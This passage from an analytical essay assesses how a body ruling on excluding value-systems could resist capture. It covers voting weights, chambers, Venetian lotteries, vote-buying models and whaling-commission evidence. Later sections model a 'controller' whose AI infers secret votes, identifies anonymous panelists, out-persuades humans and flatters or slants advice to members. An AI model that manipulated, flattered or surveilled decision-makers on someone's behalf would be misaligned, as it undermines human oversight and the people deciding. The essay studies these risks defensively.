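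The geographer Joseph Schwartzberg proposed averaging the three shares instead, to give each state a single number of votes. Citizens for Global Solutions' *Restructuring the United Nations through Weighted Voting* puts the United States at about 9 percent of the total and China at nearly 10. On those figures, it takes at least six countries to block a two-thirds decision, but only two under the triad. In *The General Assembly*, Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) suggest a similar average but replace contributions with the size of each country's economy. If the three shares counted equally, a country with nine tenths of the world economy would get 30 percent of the votes from its economy alone.

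### Chambers with different members

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor, gives groups with different interests their own chambers. Its Council has 36 member states. Four large consumers of the minerals form one chamber, four large investors in seabed mining a second, four large exporters a third, and developing countries in the remaining seats a fourth. If the Council can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of those voting, and a majority in any one chamber can block it (treaty text on ChanRobles Virtual Law Library).

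According to Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, states changed the Authority's decision rules in 1994 to make them acceptable to more countries, though the United States still stayed out. Three of the four investors can now block what the other 33 members want, so a controller could block decisions by capturing three investors, only 8 percent of the Council. The rules require only that no chamber oppose a decision. If every chamber had to approve it, two members of a four-member chamber could block it.

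Most plans for a world legislature also have two chambers. The Global Challenges Foundation's *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century* (2018) would give states one vote each in the General Assembly and add a parliament of up to 800 members, with most seats allotted by population. Indigenous peoples, young people and local authorities would each have three non-voting delegates. An article on openDemocracy proposes that global rules should need the support of two thirds of both a citizens' chamber and a states' chamber.

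The UN already requires two approvals to admit a country. The Security Council must recommend it, and two thirds of the Assembly must agree. Lopez-Claros and colleagues report that in the UN's first ten years, the Soviet Union cast at least 80 vetoes in the Council, the vast majority of them against applicants, and only ten new members got in. Most of the Assembly was friendly to the United States, but it couldn't admit applicants the Council had blocked.

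### What each extra approval costs

Suppose the controller has a 20 percent chance of capturing each chamber, independently of the others, and that uncaptured chambers decide correctly. If two chambers must approve an exclusion, the controller can force an exclusion only by capturing both, which has a probability of 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). It can block an exclusion by capturing either chamber, which has a probability of 36 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8).

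| Chambers that must vote to exclude | Chance of forcing | Chance of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| The only chamber | 20% | 20% |
| Both of two | 4% | 36% |
| All three | 0.8% | 49% |
| Any two of three | 10% | 10% |

If all three chambers must approve an exclusion, the tradition in case A is very unlikely to be excluded, but the cruel controller in case B avoids exclusion about half the time. Letting any two of the three decide, as with successive panels, halves both risks.

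However, the last row assumes that the chambers are equally hard to capture. If the chance of capture is 5 percent for a citizens' chamber, 20 percent for a states' chamber and 40 percent for a panel of experts, the controller captures at least two of them about 10 percent of the time. The citizens' chamber alone would be captured only about half as often. Founders who knew which design was strongest might therefore do better to use only that one. Combining designs protects founders who don't know from relying on a weak one, but only if the chambers fail independently.

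### Lots and elections in Venice

Venice combined selection by lot with election, without creating separate chambers. From 1268 to 1797, its nobles chose each doge, the head of the republic, in ten rounds. They drew 30 members of the Great Council by lot, then nine of those 30. The nine elected 40 nobles, each of whom needed seven approvals. Lots reduced the 40 to 12, who elected 25. Lots reduced the 25 to nine, who elected 45, and the 45 to 11, who elected 41. The 41 elected the doge, who needed 25 approvals.

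Molinari (2020), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, thinks the procedure was meant to stop any family from planting its own candidate and gaining permanent control. As with a modern lottery, nobody knew early enough whom to bribe. Relatives couldn't serve in the same round, and the Venetians kept the voters shut away.

Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, calculated how many nobles an attacker would have to corrupt to get his candidate elected. By their formula, an attacker who corrupts 20 percent of a large electorate wins about 7 percent of the time if everyone else unites behind a rival. He wins a third of the time with 40 percent and two thirds of the time with 60 percent. In a simple majority vote, he would never win with 20 or 40 percent and would always win with 60. The lots therefore made it harder for a faction to be certain of winning, but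 gave small factions a chance they wouldn't have had in a simple majority vote.

That suits a republic that elects an old man every few years much better than it suits a body that makes permanent rulings, because someone who controlled a fifth of the electorate would have a better than even chance of choosing the winner at least once in ten attempts. The procedure also does little for very small groups. Mowbray and Gollmann assume that a winner needs a majority of the final 41, so a candidate with fewer than 21 supporters can't win. The tradition in case A has 4 percent of humanity, and the same share of the 480 nobles eligible in 1268 would have been 19 people, too few to elect a candidate on their own.

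Mowbray and Gollmann also designed a version with seven rounds that gives nearly identical results. They suspect that the rest of the original procedure was "security theatre", a long ritual that showed everyone how seriously the nobles took the choice. Complexity can also hide unfairness. In 1528, Genoa adopted an elaborate mixture of lots and votes to give 28 groups of nobles equal representation. Molinari simulated the system in *Much ado about nothing* and found it heavily biased. The founders of a body on exclusions should run similar simulations of any rules before adopting them.

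The easiest way to cheat in Venice was probably through the person who drew the lots. From 1328 this was the first boy a certain official saw after praying in St Mark's on election day. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy and sent him to the right place at the right time. Their modern remedy is to combine random numbers from several sources. The result is random if even one source is honest, so the controller would have to corrupt all of them to rig the draw. Governments, churches and universities could each supply a number, sealed so that none could adjust its own after seeing the others. Adding a source of random numbers, unlike adding a chamber, doesn't give anyone another chance to block a ruling.

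### Members who judge their own side

A rule against voting on one's own side's values would make blocking harder, but somebody has to apply it. In the UN's early years, Security Council members sometimes obeyed Article 27(3) of the Charter, which requires parties to a dispute to abstain. In 1947 Britain didn't vote when the Council recommended that it take its dispute with Albania over the Corfu Channel to the International Court of Justice. In 1960 Argentina didn't vote on its own complaint that Israelis had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires. But in 1976 France vetoed a resolution about its rule over the island of Mayotte, although several members objected that it was a party to the dispute. Norway made a similar objection when Russia vetoed a resolution on Ukraine in 2022.

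The article doesn't name anyone to decide whether there is a dispute or who is a party to it, so a member that wants to vote can deny that the rule applies. On a body that excludes values, the other members would also be poor judges of whether it applies. In case A, a captured majority could declare that all the tradition's followers and friends had an interest, and vote without them.

A separate jury of twelve people drawn by lot would be safer. It could hear each objection to a member but would not vote on the exclusion itself. The jury should find that a member has an interest only if she holds the values under review, works for the group that holds them, or stands to gain part of its share. If "interest" included any strong opinion, the controller could use the rule to remove every member who had thought about the case.

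The body also needs a rule for the empty seat. In the EU's Council an abstention counts as a vote against, so a controller that only had to abstain would still help block the ruling. If the number of votes needed instead fell in proportion to the number of members, removing the tradition's six followers from a randomly chosen body of 150 would reduce the votes needed to exclude the tradition from 100 to 96. Giving the seat to an alternate drawn by lot would avoid both problems, and the member who leaves could still speak.

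None of this affects allies, so a controller that couldn't vote would look for another member to block action against it. In the EU, a finding that a member state may be breaching the EU's values requires four fifths of the states, according to EU Monitor's *Council decides by four fifths majority*. The accused state has no vote, but all the other governments must agree before the EU can go on to suspend any of its rights. When the Commission began this procedure against Poland in 2017, Hungary's government promised to veto any punishment.

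### Higher quotas for what nobody can undo

The founders could set a low quota for temporary rulings and a high one for permanent rulings, instead of a single quota for both. *More on Supermajority Rules*, an article in Law & Liberty, argues that constitutional provisions need to be better than ordinary laws because they last a long time and are hard to repeal, and that a supermajority requirement helps to ensure that they are. Joseph Schwartzberg likewise wanted to require as much as 75 percent of the weighted votes for changing the UN Charter or recommending sanctions, and two thirds for ordinary decisions.

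South Africa's history at the UN shows how a temporary measure can work when a permanent one is blocked. Expelling a member requires the Security Council's recommendation and a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. In October 1974, ten of the Council's 15 members voted to expel South Africa because of apartheid, but Britain, France and the United States vetoed it. Two weeks later, the Assembly stopped the South African delegation from taking part in its session, which it could do without the Council. South Africa remained a member but didn't return to its seat until 1994, when apartheid had ended.

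The equivalent here would be a pause. For two years the group could not use its share, but nobody else could take it, and any minds the group had made would stop running without being deleted. A wrongly paused tradition would get everything back except the time, which can still be a serious loss. The rules for renewing a pause matter as much as the two quotas. If a majority can renew a pause forever, it can make a ruling permanent without the votes a permanent ruling requires. If it can't, cruelty resumes when the last pause ends.

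### Three chambers and the two cases

The following body is an invention, put together from the designs above:

- **Citizens:** 150 human beings, drawn by lot from the whole world for each case. Service is compulsory.
- **States:** the 193 UN members, with votes by the square root of their population on a fixed date.
- **Experts:** 40 people, drawn by lot for each case from a qualified pool.
- **Pause:** a majority in any two chambers can pause a group's use of its share for two years. After that, only a majority of a newly drawn citizens' chamber can renew the pause, for two more years at a time.
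- **Permanent exclusion:** this takes two thirds in any two chambers, and they can vote on it only during a pause.
- **Fairness:** the accused group sends a speaker without a vote, juries decide who has an interest, and nobody inherits an excluded share.

Suppose, as before, that 40 percent of uncaptured members in each chamber would exclude the harmless tradition and 80 percent would exclude the cruel values. The table below uses the quota formulas to show roughly how many members, or what share of the states' votes, the controller has to capture. The controller must reach the required figure in two of the three columns.

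| Controller's aim | Experts | Citizens | States' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: force a pause | 8 | 26 | 17% |
| Case A: force a permanent exclusion | 18 | 66 | 44% |
| Case B: block a pause | 15 | 56 | 37.5% |
| Case B: block a permanent exclusion | 7 | 26 | 17% |

In case A the controller would probably avoid the citizens, whom it can't identify in advance, and try to win over eight experts and a sixth of the states' votes, which the seven largest governments together hold. That is worryingly few for a two-year pause. But to extend the pause, the controller would have to win over about 26 of 150 strangers, and then another 26 to extend it again two years later. If it had a one in five chance of succeeding each time, the pause would last two and a half years on average. Making the exclusion permanent would take 18 experts and 44 percent of the states' votes, more than twice as many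 of each as the initial pause.

In case B the controller could probably prevent a permanent exclusion, since seven experts and a sixth of the states' votes are enough. Preventing the first pause is much harder, and the pause continues as long as each new citizens' chamber renews it. To end it, the controller needs 56 of the 150 citizens, very few of whom will have any sympathy for cruelty. But it needs them only once, and the minds would then suffer again until two chambers voted for another pause.

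In the long run, the citizens decide most of what matters, and the other two chambers mainly decide which cases reach them. If the founders trusted governments or experts more, they could give one of those chambers the power to renew pauses, but the body would then take on that chamber's weaknesses instead of the citizens'. All three chambers also rely on the same people to run the lotteries, maintain the lists of jurors and hold the paused shares. A controller that captured those people might not need to capture the chambers.

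## Whether members can be bought or threatened

The tables so far show how many members a controller has to capture, but not how much it would have to pay them. A buyer who words the offer cleverly can get 100 votes for almost nothing, but might have to pay a single official far more.

### Three neighbours and a developer

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2004) describes three neighbours who own a green space together. A developer wants to buy it very cheaply and cram it with houses. All three would hate this, and she needs two of their votes. She promises each of them a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the ruined neighbourhood if his vote decides the outcome.

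If the other two neighbours vote the same way, his vote can't change the outcome, so he may as well vote yes and take the penny. If they split, his yes vote sells the land, but the developer compensates him in full and he is still a penny ahead. All three neighbours therefore vote yes. Because the result is three to nothing, no single vote decided it, so the developer owes no compensation and pays only three pennies for a sale that every seller opposed. If one neighbour had owned all the land, the developer would have had to compensate him in full.

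Talking to each other doesn't help the neighbours, because anyone who breaks a promise to refuse gains a penny. The offer also works on a body of any size if the buyer makes it to at least one more member than she needs. On a body of 15 where a ruling takes ten votes, she could approach 11. If all 11 vote yes, any one of them could switch without changing the result, so she owes none of them compensation. She could also approach all 15, so a unanimous vote doesn't prove that anyone wanted the result.

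The trick fails if the buyer needs every vote. When all the members vote yes under a unanimity rule, each is pivotal, so she has to compensate them all. But a unanimity rule for exclusions would help only in case A. In case B the controller needs only one no vote, and it can make the offer to two members. Both vote no, so neither is pivotal and the controller pays each of them a penny.

### What raises the price

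If members mind voting the wrong way regardless of the result, the buyer has to pay more. With three members, Dal Bó finds that the buyer must spend either three times the amount that would compensate a member for voting the wrong way, or twice the sum of that amount and the member's loss from the result, whichever is less. Suppose the sale would cost each neighbour 10,000 dollars, and each would need 1,000 dollars to make up for the guilt of voting for it. The developer can then buy all three votes for about 3,000 dollars, which compensates the neighbours for their guilt but not for their losses from the sale.

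Members who refuse every bribe are a better defence, because they make the others indispensable to the controller. If a ruling takes two thirds of 15 members and five always vote honestly against the controller, it needs all of the other ten to force the ruling and has to compensate each of them in full. Six no votes are enough to block a ruling under the same quota, so the body would need nine honest members to make blocking equally expensive. With a simple majority, seven honest members would be enough to protect against both forcing and blocking.

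Members can also agree beforehand that anyone who votes yes must pay those who vote no, which lets them raise the price the developer must pay for their votes as high as they like. But they need money and someone to enforce the agreement, and strangers who serve together for two weeks have neither. Dal Bó thinks enforcing such agreements is one use of political parties.

He also considers letting members decide by secret vote, before they vote on the proposal itself, whether to require unanimity. That would stop anyone from buying members for very little money, but in case B the controller's friends could ask for unanimity and then block the ruling with one vote.

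A rival buyer can also spoil the trick, although Dal Bó notes that the trick can still work if entering the bidding costs even a little. A rival doesn't necessarily make the members more honest, either. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) reviews several models in which the first buyer bribes more members so that the second has to spend more to undo the bribes. The tradition in case A would have to outbid the controller, and the victims in case B couldn't bid because they own nothing.

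### Why a buyer might pay everybody

The developer's offer depends on how all three neighbours vote, but Louis-Sidois and Musolff study a buyer who can offer only a fixed sum for each yes vote. She doesn't know how much each member would lose from the proposal, only that the loss is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The proposal needs two of three votes to pass, and she wants to be certain of winning.

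If she bribes only two members, she needs both, so she has to offer each of them 1 in case he would lose that much. She pays 2 in total.

If she bribes all three, each member knows that his vote may not matter. Suppose members vote yes when their loss would be less than some level v, so that each votes yes with probability v. A member's vote decides the outcome only if the other two split, which has probability 2v(1 − v). If his own loss would be exactly v, his expected loss from voting yes is v times that probability, or 2v²(1 − v). This is largest when v is 2/3, where it equals 8/27. A bribe slightly above 8/27 is therefore enough to win over every member, and the buyer pays just over 8/9 in total, less than half the price of bribing two.

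Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that, in larger bodies, the buyer should bribe at least about 50 percent more members than she needs, or everyone if there aren't that many. With a two-thirds quota, that means practically the whole body. The table applies their formula to four of the bodies discussed earlier, assuming that every member starts out opposed to what the controller wants. The unit is the largest loss any member could suffer.

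| Body, with a two-thirds quota | To force, bribing only as many as needed | To force, bribing everyone | To block, bribing only as many as needed | To block, bribing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 spokespeople | 10 | 2.1 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 40 experts | 27 | 3.6 | 14 | 1.8 |
| 150 citizens | 100 | 6.9 | 51 | 3.5 |
| 193 states with equal votes | 129 | 7.9 | 65 | 3.9 |

A body with ten times as many members costs only about three times as much. If the most reluctant citizen would want a million dollars, the controller could force a ruling through the citizens' chamber for about 7 million instead of 100 million. Members of a large body should at least vote simultaneously, because Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that voting one after another makes large bodies cheaper to buy. (It makes small ones more expensive.)

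### Hiding the members' names

Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016), in *A Capture Theory of Committees*, are more optimistic about larger panels. In their model, whoever appoints the panel does best to require unanimous approval, because members whose votes aren't needed cost money without making bribery harder. Each extra member then raises the total cost of bribery and makes it more likely that the panel includes someone very hard to corrupt, who can block approval alone.

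The panel size needed to deter bribery depends on how much the buyer stands to gain. In the paper's main example, it grows with the square root of that stake. If five members are enough for some stake, a stake 100 times larger requires 50, and one a million times larger requires 5,000. Someone bargaining over galaxies could easily have a stake that large.

A panel can have fewer members if their names are secret. In the same example, the panel could shrink from five members to three if the buyer knew only that they came from a pool of nine to twelve people, because she would have to bribe the whole pool. Name-Correa and Yildirim recommend announcing the number of members but not their names. If the number were secret too, whoever appointed the panel might save money by making it smaller, and the buyer would expect that.

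Anonymity should suit a citizens' chamber very well, because a lottery among all of humanity has the largest possible pool. But the organisers would have to hide the identities of 150 people who had suddenly left their jobs, and the organisers themselves would know the names.

### Secret and open votes

If the neighbours vote by secret ballot, the developer can't tell who voted yes or whose vote was pivotal. She can only offer to pay them if the sale goes through, and Dal Bó shows that she then has to promise full compensation to two of the three. By the same reasoning, forcing a ruling through a body of 150 would cost 100 full compensations instead of 101 pennies.

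However, a secret ballot also prevents the public from seeing which members sold their votes, so the public can only replace all of them or none. Dal Bó calculates that with three members, open voting makes bribery cheaper unless the personal loss from casting a wrong vote is at least twice the loss from the result. Then the price is the same either way, and open voting is better because the public can remove the corrupt members and keep the rest. He adds that this works only if the public is well informed. If the public would reward members for voting wrongly, they should vote in secret.

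Citizens chosen by lot represent nobody else and never stand for re-election, so they should vote secretly. They also mustn't be able to prove how they voted, since a member who can prove it can sell her vote. Choosing between secret and open voting is harder for governments. Open voting would help in case B, where most of the public would be on the victims' side, but in case A it could expose a government to punishment for protecting an unpopular tradition.

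Name-Correa and Yildirim suggest making members justify a vote for approval in writing. A bad decision is harder to defend, so this raises the price of buying one. But signed reasons would reveal how members voted, and unsigned ones might too, if the controller's AI had read enough of the members' emails to recognise their writing.

### Votes on whaling

The International Whaling Commission gives each member state one vote, and any country can join for a modest fee. In 1982 it voted to suspend commercial whaling, and critics have long accused Japan of buying votes to reverse the decision. Japan proposed secret ballots at every yearly meeting from 2001 to 2006. In 2010 the Sunday Times of London secretly filmed officials from six developing countries negotiating with reporters who claimed to represent a Swiss billionaire seeking to buy anti-whaling votes (Associated Press, *Japanese vote buying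 the buzz of whaling meet*, 2010).

Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, looked for vote buying in the aid figures. The whaling commission suits such a study because it deals with one subject and its big donors never change sides. On 163 proposals between 1991 and 2006, the United States voted with Japan twice and Britain did so four times. Poorer members did change sides, and new ones joined, including landlocked Mongolia and Mali. Dippel compared how aid from Japan changed when a country joined the pro-whaling side with how aid from the United States, Britain and France changed.

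Japan's yearly aid to such a country rose by about 9 dollars per inhabitant one year after it joined and by about 18 dollars after two years, where it stayed. Aid didn't rise before the country joined, which suggests that it was a reward for joining. For a country of 70,000 people, roughly the size of Dominica, 18 dollars per inhabitant is less than 1.3 million dollars a year.

Aid from the three anti-whaling donors fell by a similar amount, but the decline began three or four years before the country joined. The donors may have been punishing the country, or it may have joined Japan's side because it was already losing their aid.

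Japan denied buying votes. Its alternate commissioner pointed out in Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002) that anti-whaling India received 187 times as much Japanese aid as pro-whaling St Vincent and the Grenadines. But India had about 10,000 times as many people, so St Vincent got roughly fifty times as much per person. Comparing aid between countries doesn't affect Dippel's result, because he measured changes in each country's aid. A more serious problem for his result is that a few small Caribbean islands account for much of the effect. They might also have become friendlier to Japan for some other reason and received both more aid and more invitations to vote with it.

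Researchers also disagree about the earlier evidence. Miller and Dolšak (2007) and Strand and Tuman (2009) studied the link between whaling votes and Japanese aid. Dippel objects that they looked at no donor besides Japan, so they couldn't tell what would have happened to aid without the votes. When he repeated their analyses, the results disappeared once he accounted for either lasting differences between countries or the correlation between one country's figures in different years.

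If Japan was buying votes, it didn't get what it most wanted, which was an end to the suspension. That takes three quarters of the votes, according to ENN's *Japanese Aid to Smaller Nations Coincides with Whaling Votes* (Dippel says two thirds), and the pro-whaling side never came close. It did pass a declaration in 2006, but that needed only a simple majority. Imawan and Surwandono (2025), in *The Failure of Japanese Whale Diplomacy*, judge the whole effort a failure. The high quota therefore seems to have kept a buyer from changing the commission's rules, as it would protect the tradition in case A, but a buyer who only wanted to keep the suspension would have needed far fewer votes.

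Japan's requests for secret ballots look odd for a country buying votes, which would normally want to check how members voted. Dippel's explanation is that most people in the pro-whaling countries didn't support whaling, according to a poll for the World Wildlife Fund. Secret ballots would have protected their governments from their own voters, and so might have lowered what Japan had to pay.

Evidence from larger organisations is harder to interpret. *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General* (2020) reports that studies of American aid and votes in the UN General Assembly have reached conflicting results. Buyers can also pay through somebody else. The Journal of Politics blog's *Governments use international organizations to hide contentious foreign policies* argues that the loans less friendly countries got when they voted with the United States may have been a way to hide who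 was buying the votes. A rule against taking the controller's money would therefore have to cover money from any lender or charity that the controller influenced.

### A buyer with advanced AI

All of these buyers are ordinary companies and governments. We can only infer what would change if a buyer controlled advanced AI, but most of the changes would favour the buyer.

Dal Bó's trick works only if members believe the developer would pay the full compensation, even though the developer never expects to have to. A controller that owned much of the world economy could promise a member almost anything, and could show the member that an AI system already held the money and would pay it automatically. Dal Bó mentions that a buyer who deals with a series of committees has a reason to keep its promises, and a controller might deal with this body for centuries.

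He also expects complicated offers to cause arguments and delays. That protects members when a buyer has to explain pivotal votes to each of them in private, but an AI could explain the offer to 150 people at once, in fifty languages, and estimate the least each would accept.

Secrecy would be much harder to maintain. Dal Bó remarks in a footnote that a spy could reveal secret votes to the buyer, who would then know more than the public. The controller's AI might work out a member's vote from her voice, her messages or a camera near the ballot box. It might also identify the members of an anonymous panel by checking who has stopped going to work. Members might wrongly believe that it could do these things, and would then vote as if it could.

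Threats would probably be a greater danger than bribes. Name-Correa and Yildirim observe that an outsider trying to influence a panel has to pay a bribe if it works, but has to carry out a threat only if it fails. In their model, a larger panel still helps against threats, because the outsider can do only limited harm and has to divide it among more members.

If the controller can see the votes, it doesn't have to divide its resources among the members. Suppose it can ruin only one of 150 members. It numbers them and announces that if anyone defies it, it will ruin the defiant member with the lowest number. Member 1 would certainly be ruined if she defied it, so she obeys. Member 2 knows she will obey, so he would certainly be ruined if he defied it, and he obeys too. The same reasoning applies to each member down to member 150. If they all reason this way, the controller gets the whole body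 to obey without hurting anyone.

Real people aren't so predictable, and if member 1 were brave enough to defy the threat, everyone after her could safely do the same. But a controller that knew the members well would put the bravest last. It needs only 100 votes to force a ruling, so it could ignore the 50 bravest.

A large body's best protection may be the number of people who could report the controller. To use Dal Bó's trick on 150 citizens, the controller has to approach at least 101 of them. If each has a 1 percent chance of reporting the offer, there is a 64 percent chance that somebody will. With 11 of 15 spokespeople, that chance is about 10 percent. The body could pay members who report an offer more than the offer was worth, and protect their families for life. A report should lead to a new panel rather than end the case, because otherwise the controller in case B could escape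 by having a friend report a bribe.

### The designs in order of resistance

Judged only by how hard their members are to bribe or threaten, the designs rank roughly as follows, with the most resistant first:

1. **Citizens drawn by lot.** The controller doesn't know them in advance, has to approach a great many of them, and may never learn their names or votes. They are poor enough to tempt, however, and have no bodyguards, so they need protection during and after their service.
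2. **The three-chamber body.** The controller can avoid the citizens at first and buy experts and governments, but it needs the citizens to prolong a pause in case A or end one in case B.
3. **Experts.** They have reputations to lose, which raises the price of a bad vote. But there are few of them and their field is small, so their names are easier to guess. A permanent panel with published names would be easier to buy than one drawn by lot for each case.
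4. **States.** Everyone knows who the governments are, and a bribe can look like ordinary aid. It can even please the voters who would otherwise punish a bad vote. Dippel thinks the willingness of small countries to sell their votes counts against equal votes and in favour of also counting population. That makes sense against bribes, since India would cost far more than Dominica, but a threat to one large government could be worth dozens of small ones.
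5. **Spokespeople for traditions.** Fifteen well-known people with permanent seats are easy to find and to follow, and six of them can block a ruling. Their followers may watch them closely, but the controller could offer the followers something too.
6. **Any body with a single-member veto.** It is hard to force, but in case B the controller needs only one deputy like the Pole with the Prussian gold.

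Rotation would improve any of these except the first, which already has it, but only if the controller learned the new members' names late. Donors who favour temporary members of the Security Council learn those members' names early.

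## Whether members can be persuaded by the controller's AI

The controller's AI can still persuade a member who refuses every bribe and ignores every threat. If it does, she will vote as the controller wants and believe that she is doing the right thing. She will have no bribe or threat to report. A secret ballot won't help, because she would vote the same way in public.

### Chatbots against debating champions

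Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with the most persuasive people they could find. In three of their four experiments, online participants rated a proposal about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them which it was, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their ratings on average, relative to a chat about something unrelated to politics.

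| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to 1,000 pounds. Their coaching was to practise against the AI that had beaten them and look up what it would have written in their place.

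After talking to the AI, 48 percent of participants who had initially opposed a proposal supported it, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. If, as before, 40 percent of members would exclude the harmless tradition in case A, and the controller's AI converted 48 percent of the others, 69 percent would favour exclusion. That is enough to pass a two-thirds vote without bribing anyone. If human persuaders converted 34 percent of the others instead, support would reach only about 60 percent and the vote would fail. In case B, where 80 percent would exclude the cruel values, the AI could block exclusion by changing the minds of just over one in six of them.

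These sums probably exaggerate the danger. Nobody argued the other side in the experiments, the debaters had picked proposals they expected to argue well, and the participants had no duty to get the answer right. But the AI also changed what people did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by 21.

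When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading offers little protection if a ruling is permanent, because the controller needs the members' agreement only on the day they vote.

### Thirty-seven claims in one conversation

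The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much was false. So a member's feeling that she has learned a lot is poor evidence that she has.

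*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger study in *Science*, also found that information persuades. In it, 19 AI models argued with 76,977 people in Britain. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving it information about the person added less than one point. Hiding the members' names, which makes bribery harder, would therefore do little to protect them from persuasion.

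Larger models were more persuasive, but further training could matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Training for persuasion also raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. The tradition in case A might therefore be able to afford a persuasive AI of its own.

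### Voters, doctors and judges

Other experiments have found smaller effects, or none. In one, according to *Scientific American*, chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with more than 2,000 Americans and moved their preferences by only a couple of points out of 100. People presumably hold preferences between candidates more firmly than opinions about a policy. If so, the members most open to persuasion in case A would be the indifferent ones, who are probably also the most numerous.

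*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that chatbots moved opinions on immigration more than a video of a human advocate did. But the video lasted a minute at most and couldn't respond to viewers. In *This House Debates AI*, an older model, Llama 3.1, won 51 percent of 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters. Raters judged who had debated better, so the result doesn't show whether the model changed their minds.

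Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes*, found that people thought AI advisers more convincing than human ones, but talking to either did not change their donations. This seems to conflict with the Save the Children result, most likely because the fundraising AI was instructed to raise donations, while an adviser's job is to help someone decide.

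Nobody appears to have tested a persuasive AI on judges, legislators or a sitting citizens' assembly. For judges, the nearest evidence is a review by Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, which concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But the review is mainly about automated risk assessments, which provide a score without responding to a judge's objections.

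Doctors seem easier to influence, even indirectly. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a month-long trial, covering more than 10,000 visits to a large Chinese public hospital, in which some patients could consult a chatbot before their appointments. Access to the chatbot reduced the share of patients given any prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 percent, and each change in treatment followed the direction of the AI's advice. An expert panel that refused to speak to the controller's AI could likewise hear its arguments from witnesses who had spoken to it.

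AI assistants can also weaken cooperation within a group. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, gave AI assistants to 1,283 people playing games in which a small group succeeds if its members contribute enough. Assistants that encouraged cooperation raised contributions, but only for the first few rounds. Assistants that supplied excuses for selfishness had a larger and longer-lasting effect. This suggests that a controller in case A would find it easier to give members excuses for taking the tradition's share than someone else would find it to encourage cooperation.

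People also copy each other. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants changed their attitudes more after watching an AI agent in the same position as them accept an argument, and an agent that held out may have made them more resistant. One captured member who pretended to be persuaded in open discussion might therefore lead several honest members to change their minds.

### A hundred members with one adviser

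Large bodies have an advantage that doesn't depend on anyone's courage: individual mistakes tend to cancel out. But they cancel only if the members make different mistakes. Suppose each of n members estimates how much harm a practice does, each estimate has an error with variance σ², and any two members' errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is then

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the body is worth:

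m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

If r is 0.2, a body of 100 is worth about five independent judges. Adding members barely helps, because m can never exceed 1/r.

A shared adviser can easily produce such a correlation. If all the members consult the same AI, and its errors account for a fifth of the variance in each member's error, r is 0.2 even if their errors are otherwise independent. The table applies the formula to the bodies discussed earlier.

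| Members | Worth at r = 0.05 | Worth at r = 0.2 | Worth at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 spokespeople | 8.8 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 40 experts | 13.6 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 150 citizens | 17.8 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 193 states | 18.2 | 4.9 | 2.0 |

These are honest mistakes. But if the controller deliberately slants the AI's advice, every member will be biased in the direction the controller chose, and adding members won't average out the bias.

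Nobody has measured r for a body like this, and there is still little evidence that people who use the same models come to think alike. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents exchanged messages in pairs over 40 rounds. The people's wording moved towards the agents', and some groups settled on expressions the agents had led them to. Participants were less willing to adopt wording from a partner they thought was an AI, but this reluctance weakened when the group contained many agents. The experiment concerned how people describe things, so it is only indirect evidence about whether AI can change what they think is cruel.

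Ordinary chatbots might even keep members from agreeing. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the view the user leaned towards. Two members who disagreed would tend to hear different arguments from the same chatbot. A controller could exploit this by having its AI flatter the members who agreed with the controller and argue with the rest.

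### What members lose without AI

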